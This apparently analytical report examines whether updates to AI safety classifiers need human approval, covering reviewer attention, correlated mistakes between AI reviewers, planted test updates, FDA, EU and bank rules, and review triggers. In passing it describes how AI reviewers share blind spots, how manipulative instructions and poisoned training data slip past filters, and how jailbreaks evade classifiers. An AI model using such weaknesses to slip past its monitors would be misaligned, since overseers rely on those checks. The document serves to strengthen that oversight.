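Most updates are fine, and people tend to miss rare things. Wolfe and colleagues discovered this in experiments where people searched images for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

The effect also appears in hospitals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session, where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers during routine screening than in the separate session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search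 performance* puts radiologists' miss rate at up to 30%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity had a large effect on misses overall. Small studies tended to report the largest effects, which suggests that the average is somewhat inflated. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, rarity didn't increase misses even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

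Caruso and colleagues also found that people looking for rare targets don't reliably get worse at telling targets from other things. They just need more evidence before they report one. A person has a threshold, like a classifier, and rarity raises it. Psychologists measure the ability to tell the two apart as

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a rate into a distance on the normal curve. A reviewer with a $d'$ of 2.5 could catch 93% of bad updates while wrongly objecting to 15% of good ones. With a higher threshold and the same ability, the reviewer would catch 70% and wrongly object to about 2%. After months of good updates, a reviewer might drift from the first pattern to the second without becoming any less skilled.

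Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from the shift, since radiologists and airport screeners showed about as much of it as novices. Immediate feedback on every decision made the shift larger, probably because it kept reminding people how rare targets were. A reviewer who is told after each release that all went well may similarly learn that bad updates are rare.

Reviewers may also miss bad updates because their attention wanders. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses in attention. If that also holds for reviewers, short sessions should help.

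All these experiments used images, usually viewed for a few seconds. Reviewing an update well takes much longer and requires reasoning, so the size of the effect may be quite different. Its direction is probably the same, because a reviewer who expects an update to be fine has less reason to keep looking.

### What software surveys say about approval

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group now at Google Cloud, surveys people who build and run software. Its *State of DevOps 2019* (2019) found no evidence that requiring formal approval from an outside body, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board, was associated with fewer failed changes. People in organisations that required this approval were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest performance group than people in organisations that didn't. Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report Is Here* (2014),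 a blog post by one of the researchers, had similarly concluded that outside approval slows delivery "while doing almost nothing to improve stability".

The surveys are only weak evidence that approval doesn't prevent failures. They compare organisations at a single moment, and DORA itself notes that organisations often add approvals after releases have gone wrong. If unreliable organisations adopt approval and it reduces their failures to the average, a survey would find no difference between them and everyone else.

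The figure of 2.6 also partly reflects speed. DORA sorts organisations by how often they release, how long a change takes to reach users, how quickly they recover, and how often changes fail. Waiting for approval lengthens the time a change takes to reach users, so an organisation could fall into a lower group without having more failures.

The findings are also uncertain because DORA recruited people through email lists and social media and relied on their descriptions of their own organisations. In the 2019 report, DORA wrote that heavyweight approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which literally means that it was associated with fewer failures. This is probably a slip, since DORA reported no such benefit in the next paragraph.

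The 2014 finding about failures is even weaker evidence. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, based on more than 9,200 responses, found that the failure rate didn't correlate with any specific practice. By that standard, automated testing doesn't prevent failures either, though almost everyone believes it does. The failure rate also leaves out faults that nobody noticed, so a survey like this couldn't show whether reviewers catch silent regressions.

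*A review of Accelerate*, an engineer's critique of the book based on this research, calls its claim to scientific validation questionable but considers the advice mostly fine. That seems a fair judgement of the approval findings too. DORA found that more approvals led to larger and less frequent releases, which failed more often. This finding is especially plausible for classifiers, because if a company saves up five fixes for a monthly meeting, engineers will find it harder to tell which one caused a problem.

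DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague of the author approve each change, supported by automatic tests, with extra scrutiny for high-risk changes, so a person still signs off on every change. The page also lists "treating all changes equally" as a common mistake, because it leaves people too little time for the changes that need concentration. According to *Chapter 7*, a set of study notes on the same book, requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant link with performance.

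### What sign-off does besides catching faults

Defenders of sign-off can reply that it has value beyond the bad updates that reviewers refuse. Many regulations require someone other than the author to approve a change, so that nobody controls the whole process alone. Without that rule, one dishonest or careless employee could add an exemption for a customer and nobody else would know.

Requiring approval may also deter mistakes. An engineer who expects a colleague to read the changed verdicts has a reason to read them first and fix anything embarrassing. The reviewer then finds nothing wrong, so a low number of refusals can mean that review is working. But this works only if engineers believe somebody will look, and they will soon stop believing it if approvals always arrive within a minute.

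Reviewers also know things that the tests don't cover. A toxicologist might recognise that twenty newly allowed questions, each harmless alone, are steps in making one poison. Someone who knows that the policy changed last week might notice that the test labels still follow the old rule. This supports review by people with relevant knowledge and time to use it, more than it supports having a manager sign off on a summary.

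Accountability is harder to weigh. When an update affects what people may ask, users and regulators can reasonably expect a person to answer for it. But that person doesn't have to approve every version. Making someone sign 200 forms they can't properly check mainly provides a person to blame afterwards. A company could instead hold someone responsible for the rules and release limits who has the power to change them.

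### Many short reviews or a few long ones

Suppose a company makes 200 updates in a year and 2 of them are bad. It could give every update a ten-minute approval, or have reviewers spend an hour on each of the 20 that look riskiest. The catch rates below are assumptions.

| | Short approval of every update | Long review of the riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| Updates reviewed | 200 | 20 |
| Time for each | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
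| Total time | 33 hours | 20 hours |
| Bad updates among those reviewed | 2 | 1.8 (90% of them) |
| Share of those that reviewers catch | 50% | 80% |
| Bad updates caught, on average | 1 | 1.44 |

The long reviews catch more bad updates in less time. They should also weaken the rare-target effect, because 9% of the reviewed updates are bad instead of 1%. Fewer good updates have to wait, too. If reviewers wrongly refused 5% of the good updates they reviewed, they would hold up about ten with the first method and about one with the long reviews.

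The result depends heavily on how well the company can pick out risky updates. If reviewers catch 80% of the bad updates they examine, the 20 chosen updates must include at least 62.5% of all the bad ones to match the short approvals. If the company chose the 20 at random, they would include only 10% of the bad updates on average, and reviewers would catch an average of 0.16. The short approvals might also do much worse than assumed. If reviewers were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, ten-minute approvals would catch 0.27 bad updates instead of 1.

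A company could combine the two methods by adding ten-minute approvals for the other 180 updates. That would take 30 more hours and catch another 0.1 bad updates on average. Spending those 30 hours writing new tests would probably do more good, since software can then run the tests on every later version.

### Can another AI model do the reviewing?

An AI reviewer could read all 1,000 changed verdicts in minutes without getting tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's catch rate stayed the same throughout each session. The main concern is that an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the classifier it reviews, or as the models that wrote and labelled the training data.

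Language models share mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used as graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. Claude may therefore be too lenient when asked to approve a classifier built from Claude.

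Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time on a general test, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On a safety dataset, their average accuracy was 71%, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

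Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows how much a second reviewer adds. If two reviewers miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of bad updates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, then the share that both miss is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The table applies it to a few cases. Hossain and colleagues measured the correlation of 0.56 for the three models on the general test.

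| Share each reviewer misses | Correlation | Share both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| 10% | 0.28 | 3.5% |
| 5% | 0.56 | 2.9% |

If two reviewers make mistakes independently, the second catches nine-tenths of what the first misses. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.56, the second catches only four-tenths. Halving each reviewer's miss rate helps slightly more than halving the correlation. This fits what Gorbett and colleagues found when they paired models that judged whether statements were true. In one set of tests, choosing the two models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another set, that share rose slightly. A company choosing an AI reviewer should therefore first measure each candidate's accuracy on bad updates, and not rely on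 picking a different brand.

Some combinations of models do improve accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones, majority accuracy on the safety data rose from 67% to 71%, because the two groups tended to make different mistakes. But a different type of model won't necessarily make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested cheaper models built only to make decisions and found that they made mistakes on the same cases as ordinary language models.

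People don't necessarily catch what an AI reviewer misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed the dangerous command in 116 sessions, and the testers caught it in only six (5%), well below their overall rate of 13.6%. The commands that the classifier missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Specialists given an hour might catch many more of them, but the experiment didn't test that.

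An AI reviewer could sensibly read every changed verdict and pass the most suspicious ones to a person. It can also check itself for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues give each model a statement and its opposite separately, and if the model accepts both, it must be wrong about one. Similarly, a company could ask its AI reviewer in one run whether the rules allow a request and in another whether they forbid it. If the reviewer answered yes both times, the company would send the request to a person. Nobody would need to label the request beforehand. This check won't catch consistent errors, such as when the reviewer treats a forbidden request as allowed in both runs.

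The person should also read a random sample of the verdicts that the AI reviewer did not flag, since shared mistakes would be among those. Some user requests will contain instructions meant to manipulate an AI model, so the AI reviewer should not be able to release anything itself.

### Measuring reviewers with planted updates

A company can test its reviewers by giving them updates it knows are bad. Airports already do something similar with baggage screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, software that inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener learns immediately afterwards that the threat was fake, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard need more training.

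For a safety classifier, the procedure could look like this:

1. Engineers who won't review the update make a faulty version, for example by leaving out the training examples for one jailbreak or by mislabelling a batch about one subject.
2. They check that it passes the automatic tests, because a version that fails them would never reach a reviewer.
3. It enters the normal queue with the same kind of report as any other update.
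4. The release system blocks it whatever the reviewer decides.
5. The reviewer then learns that it was a plant and sees which changed verdicts revealed the fault.

Planted updates may improve the reviewers as well as measure them. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback made the students better at finding the real targets without increasing false alarms. Some students saw the letter in all 50, which were spread among 250 ordinary displays. Others saw the 50 grouped in a short block, with the letter in only half of them, and this worked about as well. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier test of the grouped method increased false alarms. A company should therefore track how many good updates its reviewers reject.

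The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. If every planted update blocks too much, reviewers may get better at noticing false positives but not missed attacks. The planted updates should include both kinds of fault, in different languages and subjects.

A catch rate based on a few planted bad updates is very uncertain. If reviewers catch 16 out of 20, or 80%, the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. If they catch 80 out of 100, the range narrows to 71–87%. A company with 20 serious reviews a year might need to pool several years of results. It can learn faster by planting single bad verdicts, such as a known harmful request among the newly allowed ones, because one review can contain several. Planted verdicts test whether a reviewer recognises a bad verdict, but not whether they would refuse the whole update because of it.

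Even a good catch rate applies only to faults that somebody thought to plant, and real faults may be subtler. Reviewers who know that the company plants bad updates may also be more careful, but that extra care applies to real updates too, as long as reviewers can't tell the two apart.

Some protections work even when a reviewer is tired. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists breaks, task rotation, separation of roles, audits and planted tests. Yu and colleagues suggest rechecking long runs of approvals by one person, and showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside the faults that later emerged.

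Finally, a reviewer who finds a fault has to be able to stop the update. This is difficult if the reviewer reports to the manager whose deadline depends on the release, or if refusing requires a long written justification while approving takes one click. The company should let reviewers refuse with a short reason, and have someone outside the release team settle disputes. Planted updates can also test whether reviewers are able to refuse. If they write down the fault but approve the update anyway, they noticed the problem but lacked the authority to stop it.

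## What do existing rules require before a model is changed?

Medical software that learns from patient data needs regular retraining, as a safety classifier does, and a bad version can do harm before anyone notices. In the United States, the maker of such software normally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, makers can instead describe future updates in a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the software, they can release those updates without a new submission.

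### The FDA's change control plan

The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends the same three parts as the FDA's December 2024 edition, which gives the hypothetical example of alarm software for an intensive care unit. The software reads signals such as blood pressure and oxygen levels, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. Its maker wants fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies, much like a company that wants its filter to block fewer harmless requests. The plan would contain:

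1. A description of modifications. The maker lists each planned change and says whether people or software will carry it out. Here the change is retraining on more data to reduce false alarms.
2. A modification protocol. This sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release, and it fixes the pass marks in advance. The false alarm rate has to fall significantly, while sensitivity (the share of emergencies that the software detects) has to stay within a set margin of the original device's.
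3. An impact assessment. The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The FDA leaves the figures in its example blank, so suppose the original software detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is 3 percentage points. The maker then has to show that a new version detects more than 87%. A version that detects 89% of 2,000 test emergencies passes, because its true detection rate is unlikely to be below about 87.5%. A version that detects 89% of only 300 fails, because its true rate could be as low as 85%, so the maker can't get a version through by testing it on too few cases.

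Measuring the margin from the original device also stops small losses from adding up, which Sangfor's 5-point allowance did not do. More generally, the FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the last modified version. Feng and colleagues' simulations of gradual decline support using both comparisons.

Later in the example, a retrained version turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this but needs a new submission to do so, because the plan contained no tests for predictions. In another example, about ventilator settings, the maker had planned the change but could not use the plan's method to determine the correct answers for its data. It used a different method, so it also needs a new submission. For a safety classifier, the equivalent would be labelling the data by a different rule from the one in the plan.

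If a version fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must record the failure and not release the change. It can test again if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This makes it harder to keep retesting until a version passes by luck. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission too. The current guidance includes a flowchart for deciding what to do (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A maker that releases a significant change outside its plan risks having the product seized.

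In the guidance, the FDA also says it will consider plans for devices that update themselves automatically. It suggests that makers set firm boundaries on what the software may change and advises them to discuss such plans early. But an authorised plan removes only the FDA's review of each change. The quality rules that the 2024 edition cites also require makers to review and approve design changes and to record those approvals. In February 2026 an international standard, ISO 13485, replaced most of these rules, and the FDA considers its requirements substantially similar. The guidance doesn't explain how a maker would approve each change to a device that learns continuously. The guidance is therefore good evidence that a regulator can approve updates in advance, but weaker evidence that nobody at the company needs to approve them.

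Medical devices are also easier to test than safety classifiers. Patients don't try to evade a heart-rhythm alarm, and an emergency that the alarm missed usually becomes obvious. A classifier's misses often go unnoticed, so a company would struggle to show that the miss rate had stayed within a margin.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar arrangement for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before releasing one, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those for accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The provider has to do a new assessment if it later makes a substantial modification, which is a change that the original assessment didn't plan for and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

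The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release. Under myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, adds that the provider must also have assessed the change beforehand. A provider that wants to retrain every month can therefore describe and assess the retraining once, before release.

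It is less clear which unplanned changes count. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European research centre on regulation, considers three changes to a hiring tool:

- The employer retrains it on the past year's applications, which may shift its accuracy for some groups.
- The employer lowers the score that an applicant needs to reach the shortlist.
- The vendor replaces the language model underneath.

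Each resembles a kind of update to safety classifiers, and CERRE treats all three as open questions. The new shortlist score involves no new code or training data, yet it can change who gets an interview. CERRE also lists reconfigured input or output filters, replaced guardrails and new safety thresholds among the changes that may affect compliance. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines. CERRE suggests that they include lists of examples, and points to draft guidance under another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, on assessing whether a software update allows new kinds of attack or makes a known risk more likely.

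A provider can avoid many later assessments by describing a wide range of changes in the first one. But a wider range is harder to test in advance, which is presumably why the FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes.

Even a well-planned update can make another system perform worse. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's software to estimate each patient's surgical risk. A second vendor's alarm system uses that estimate to set how closely it monitors the patient after the operation. The first vendor recalibrates its software as planned and makes it more accurate, but the alarm system was tested with the old estimates and may now perform worse. The probes that Shire and Kim tested depended on the guarded model in the same way.

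The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not "testing in real-world conditions". CERRE points out that companies often test a new version by releasing it to some of their existing users, and that it is unclear whether the exemption covers these staged rollouts. High-risk systems have a separate legal route for real-world testing, with its own conditions.

### When the EU rules apply, and to which filters

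*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A company might therefore put off a useful improvement to an older system, because the change would bring the whole system under the new rules.

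An ordinary chatbot's safety filter would normally fall outside these duties. The European Union now defines a safety component partly by its purpose of preventing or reducing risks to health and safety, and a filter against weapons instructions seems to fit that definition. But being a safety component makes an AI system high-risk only in certain settings, mainly in products that need an outside safety assessment under other EU laws. A general chatbot is not such a product, and general conversation is not one of the uses the law lists as high-risk. If another company built a hiring tool on the chatbot, that company would become the provider of a high-risk system, and a change to the filter inside it could then fall under these duties.

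One new EU rule does affect some ordinary filters. Since December 2, 2026, providers may not offer an AI system in the EU that can foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has adequate safeguards. The EU lists content classification and filtering among the possible safeguards. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, and the provider must also correct misuse that people report.

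The rules don't require anyone to approve a new version of such a filter. But the whole product could become illegal to offer if an update let these images through, or if the company left the filter unchanged after users found a way around it. For this kind of harm, waiting too long for internal approval is a legal risk as well as a safety risk.

### What US bank supervisors expect

From 2011 until 2026, US supervisors' main guidance to banks on managing statistical models was a letter known as SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is meant mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance covers conventional models, such as a classifier that flags suspicious payments, but not generative AI or AI agents. The agencies plan to ask for information about those, according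 to KPMG (2026).

Under this guidance, a bank arranges its own validation, which checks whether a model works as expected and where its limits lie. Supervisors don't approve individual models or updates. How often the bank validates a model depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. A bank that retrains a fraud classifier every night could reasonably validate the retraining procedure in depth and monitor the results, instead of validating each new version. Models that matter little to the business may need only monitoring.

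The Federal Reserve also describes "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed.

Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but they can start sooner if the need is urgent. They should then tell the people involved about the model's limitations and add controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. An AI company could similarly release an urgent jailbreak fix immediately and have someone review it the next day.

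The guidance's definition of a model leaves out fixed rules that don't rest on statistical, economic or financial theory, a gap that an AI company shouldn't copy. Microsoft's worst email fault of 2026 came from a logic error in a rule for links, and a company that reviewed only what the guidance calls models might never have checked that rule. The guidance is also not enforceable. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

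### Approving a range of changes

The European Union lets makers of general-purpose AI models rely on an officially assessed code of practice for their separate duties under the AI Act, but following such a code doesn't create a legal presumption that they comply.

AI companies also set rules for themselves. Anthropic's 2025 report, for example, gives the company 30 days to correct changes that seriously weaken its safety case (its argument that the safeguards are strong enough). Under the FDA's plan, the decisive test comes before release. Under Anthropic's rule alone, a retrained filter that seriously weakened the safety case could stay in use for weeks, although the company's release tests might well catch it first.

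| Scheme | Can change without new outside approval or assessment | Can't | Who decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Planned changes that pass the planned tests | New uses, different methods, most changes to the plan | FDA for the plan, the maker for each change | Test results, failures and internal approvals |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Changes planned and assessed before release | Unplanned changes that affect compliance or purpose | The provider, with an outside assessor for some systems | Technical documentation |
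| EU ban on abusive sexual images | Any filter change that leaves adequate safeguards | Changes that leave safeguards inadequate | The provider, with authorities able to act later | Proof that the safeguards work |
| US bank guidance | Any change that the bank's own policy allows | No change needs a supervisor's approval | The bank, after independent challenge | Model inventory, validation and monitoring records |
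| Anthropic's 2025 report | Changes to its filters | No outside approval required | The company's Responsible Scaling Officer for serious weakening | The safety case |

The first two schemes approve a range of changes in advance instead of approving each version, and the bank guidance allows a bank to do the same. People can then make the difficult judgement when they have time for it. An expert can spend weeks questioning a plan's pass marks, which nobody could do for a new version every night.

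Under both the FDA's plan and the AI Act, the company is the first to decide whether an update falls within the range. The company has a reason to say yes, because a new submission or assessment takes time and money. The FDA leaves less room for argument by asking companies to specify each change and link it to its own tests. It is easy to check whether an update fits "Retrain on new examples of the jailbreaks listed here", and software could do it by comparing the training data with the list. But "Improve the filter's accuracy" would cover almost any update, including one that allowed a new kind of request without anyone noticing.

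## Which updates should go to a person?

Even when a range of changes has been approved in advance, somebody has to decide which updates belong in it. An AI company mostly decides this for itself. A sensible rule is to include an update if waiting for a reviewer would do more harm than the reviewer would prevent.

### Comparing the cost of waiting with the cost of a bad update

Approval before release is worth its delay when

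$$p \cdot c \cdot L > H \cdot T + R$$

Without approval, bad updates cause the company's users an average loss of $p \cdot L$. A reviewer prevents a share $c$ of that loss, so the left side is the loss prevented by the review and the right side is the review's cost.

| Term | Meaning | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | Chance that an update which passed its tests is bad | Share of similar past updates that engineers later had to correct |
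| $c$ | Share of bad updates that a reviewer catches | Planted bad updates |
| $L$ | Loss if a bad update ships | Traffic and rollback times for the number of mistakes, judgement for how bad each one is |
| $H$ | Hourly harm while the old version stays in use | Logged attacks or wrongful blocks per hour, and the same judgement |
| $T$ | Hours that approval adds | Release records |
| $R$ | Cost of the reviewer's time | Staff records |

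A company can measure $T$ and $R$ almost exactly. It can estimate $c$ roughly, and its estimate of $p$ will be too low if some faults went unnoticed. $L$ and $H$ are harder to set, because somebody has to decide how many wrongly blocked homework questions are as bad as one answered question about nerve agents. The unit doesn't matter as long as $L$, $H$ and $R$ all use it.

$T$ counts only the hours that approval adds. If the new version has to run in shadow for eight hours anyway and the reviewer finishes in that time, $T$ is zero and only $R$ counts against the review.

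The comparison comes from an older problem, when to install a security patch. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, advised administrators to install a patch once the expected cost of a faulty patch, plus the work of installing it, fell to the expected cost of a break-in without it. They checked 112 patches from 1999 to 2001 and found that vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of them. Half of those faults took more than two weeks to be discovered, and one took 500 days. Hiroshima University's *When should a security patch be released?* summarises a later model from the vendor's side, which adds the losses from attacks to the cost of developing and checking the patch. It finds that the earliest release isn't always the best.

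Administrators benefit from delaying a patch because other people install it first and discover its faults. Beattie and colleagues could therefore recommend waiting 10 or 30 days without doing anything else. Nobody else tries out an AI company's new safety classifier, so delaying an update helps only if somebody uses the time to examine it.

### A spam fix and a biology filter

Suppose 2% of updates that pass their tests are bad, a reviewer catches half of those, approval delays each update by eight hours, and the reviewer's time costs nothing. One update blocks requests to write messages for a spam campaign already under way. Another loosens a filter against biological weapons so that more people can ask about their health. The harm figures are invented.

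| | Urgent spam fix | Looser biological-weapons filter |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if a bad version ships ($L$) | 500 | 100,000 |
| Hourly harm of waiting ($H$) | 10 | 1 |
| Loss that review prevents ($p \cdot c \cdot L$) | 5 | 1,000 |
| Cost of waiting ($H \cdot T$) | 80 | 8 |
| Longest delay worth accepting | 30 minutes | 1,000 hours |
| Value of $p$ at which review breaks even | 32% | 0.016% |

The company should release the spam fix automatically and have someone review the biology update. Neither decision depends much on the exact figures. If about 18% of updates were bad, as with the patches in Beattie and colleagues' sample, reviewing the spam fix would prevent 45 units of harm but still cost 80. Reviewing the biology update would still be barely worthwhile if $L$ were a hundred times too high.

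The formula leaves out good updates that a reviewer refuses. If reviewers refused 5% of good updates and each refusal delayed the update by another two days, that would count about 24 more units against reviewing the spam fix and about 2 more against reviewing the biology update. Including these refusals somewhat strengthens the case against reviewing urgent fixes and hardly affects the decision about the biology update.

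### Which properties should trigger a review

Companies won't estimate six numbers for every update, so they need a quick way to spot the ones where $p$ or $L$ is likely to be high.

Meta does this for ordinary code with a risk score. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can catch 60% of the code changes that cause incidents by flagging 10% of all changes. If 2% of all changes were bad, 12% of the flagged ones and 0.9% of the rest would be bad. For an update where $L$ is 500, $H$ is 1, and the other figures are as before, waiting for review does 8 units of harm. Review prevents 30 units of harm if the model flagged the update and about 2 if it didn't, so a person should review the update only if it was flagged.

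Meta's RADAR system has put more than 331,000 changes into use. They caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. But RADAR picks the safest changes, so they should have done better whoever reviewed them. The experts' review of every incident is more telling, because they apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them.

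A company that updates its classifier 200 times a year has far too few failures to train a model like Meta's. It can use a list of written triggers instead. The limits below are examples.

| Property of the update | Test that sends it to a person |
|---|---|
| Severe harm | The training data or changed verdicts concern weapons that can kill many people, or child sexual abuse |
| Loosening | The new version allows over 1% of a sample of requests that the old one blocked |
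| New category or policy | The written rules differ from the last approved text |
| Data that outsiders can influence | Over 0.5% of the training examples came from users or public datasets and nobody checked them |
| Many changed verdicts | The versions disagree twice as often as two retrainings that differ only in their random seed |
| Slow or missing labels | The company couldn't detect a doubled miss rate within a week |
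| Harm that rollback can't undo | The filter guards actions with no undo, such as payments or deletions |
| New exemption | Any account or platform has weaker filtering than before |
| Change to the tests or the gate | Any test item, label, pass mark, rollout limit or trigger has changed |

**Severe harm** makes $L$ so large that even a small chance of a fault justifies a delay. The danger is real. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. According to Constantin, Anthropic's own tests found that Fable 5 could give someone trying to make a biological weapon "significant uplift". Because the blocked users were scientists, their requests may have looked a lot like legitimate research, so a specialist should review this kind of update.

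**Loosening** a classifier deserves more suspicion than tightening it because nobody complains about a dangerous answer. European banking law also treats the two directions differently. Large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and a lower estimate lets them hold less capital against losses. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* requires a bank to get approval for a model change that lowers its risk-weighted loans by at least 15% for the loans the model covers, or by at least 1.5% for the whole bank. A reduction of at least 5% for the loans the model covers requires two months' notice. An increase of any size does not by itself require approval or two months' notice.

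The bank rule is based on an update's net effect, but a safety classifier needs a stricter rule that counts the requests an update unblocks. Suppose the old and new versions each block 1,000 requests in a sample, but 100 of those blocked by the new version are different. The net change is zero, yet the update has unblocked a tenth of what the old version stopped. Engineers may in good faith describe such an update as an improvement. Claude Code's new classifier was much better overall but still missed about 2% of the attacks that the old one had caught.

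**A new category or policy** has no record of past mistakes, so we can't learn much about $p$ from the tests. It also determines what people may ask. In biology, the wording can be hard to get right. Constantin points out that developing a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom. A rule against growing pathogens would block vaccine researchers, but an exception for vaccines would give attackers a cover story. People have to decide whether an edit to the rule is right, although software can detect the edit.

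**Data that outsiders can influence** raises $p$, and accuracy tests may not detect this because an attacker will choose examples that pass them. The limit on such data has to be low, since controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the SpamBayes spam filter unusable. A confirmed jailbreak doesn't count toward the limit, because a person has already looked at the example that the software uses to generate the others.

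**Many changed verdicts** are a sign that an update has done more than its description suggests, as when a fix for one jailbreak changes the filter's verdicts on 5% of all requests. The change may be harmless, but the reason is worth finding before release. **Slow or missing labels** matter because $L$ grows with every hour that a fault goes unnoticed.

**Harm that rollback can't undo** can be quite ordinary. If a classifier lets a coding agent delete the wrong folder, restoring the old classifier won't bring the files back. The same goes for a payment, or for an email that the server rejected instead of quarantining. This trigger depends on what happens after a verdict as well as on the classifier, so a company should check it again whenever it connects the classifier to a new product.

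**New exemptions** apply to so few accounts that they barely affect the averages a release gate checks. The gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms came from a setting that nobody thought of as an update. Comparing the settings for every account and platform before and after each release would catch new gaps of this kind, but not ones that were there from the start.

**A change to the tests or the gate** affects every later update that the gate approves, and several industries treat such changes specially. Under eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the US rule on modifying nuclear plants, an operator can make many changes without asking the regulator. It needs prior approval for a change that raises the risk of an accident by more than a minimal amount or could cause a new type of accident. It also needs approval to depart from the agreed method of evaluating safety, unless the results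 are more cautious or essentially the same. Under EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026), a proposal from the European Banking Authority, a bank would have to tell its supervisor before lowering a pass mark or removing a test without replacing it. If it made its tests stricter, it could report the change afterwards. Meta bars automated tasks with "test" in their name from skipping human review.

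### The cost of too many triggers

If each of the nine triggers applied to 5% of updates, independently of the others, 37% of updates would need a review. A company that makes 200 updates a year would have to review 74 of them, and its reviewers would again be approving a long series of mostly harmless changes.

Regulators have found that requiring approval for too many changes can delay or prevent good ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says it used to require approval for so many changes that plant operators withdrew some beneficial ones to avoid the process. Operators also spent a great deal of effort evaluating insignificant changes. In 1999 the commission began allowing changes with minimal safety impact without prior approval. The EBA says that reviewing banks' requests for approval took so much of supervisors' time that improvements were delayed, and supervisors had less capacity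 to investigate problems they had found themselves. The EBA now proposes to require approval for fewer changes, but would keep it for fundamental ones such as a complete redesign, whatever their effect on the figures.

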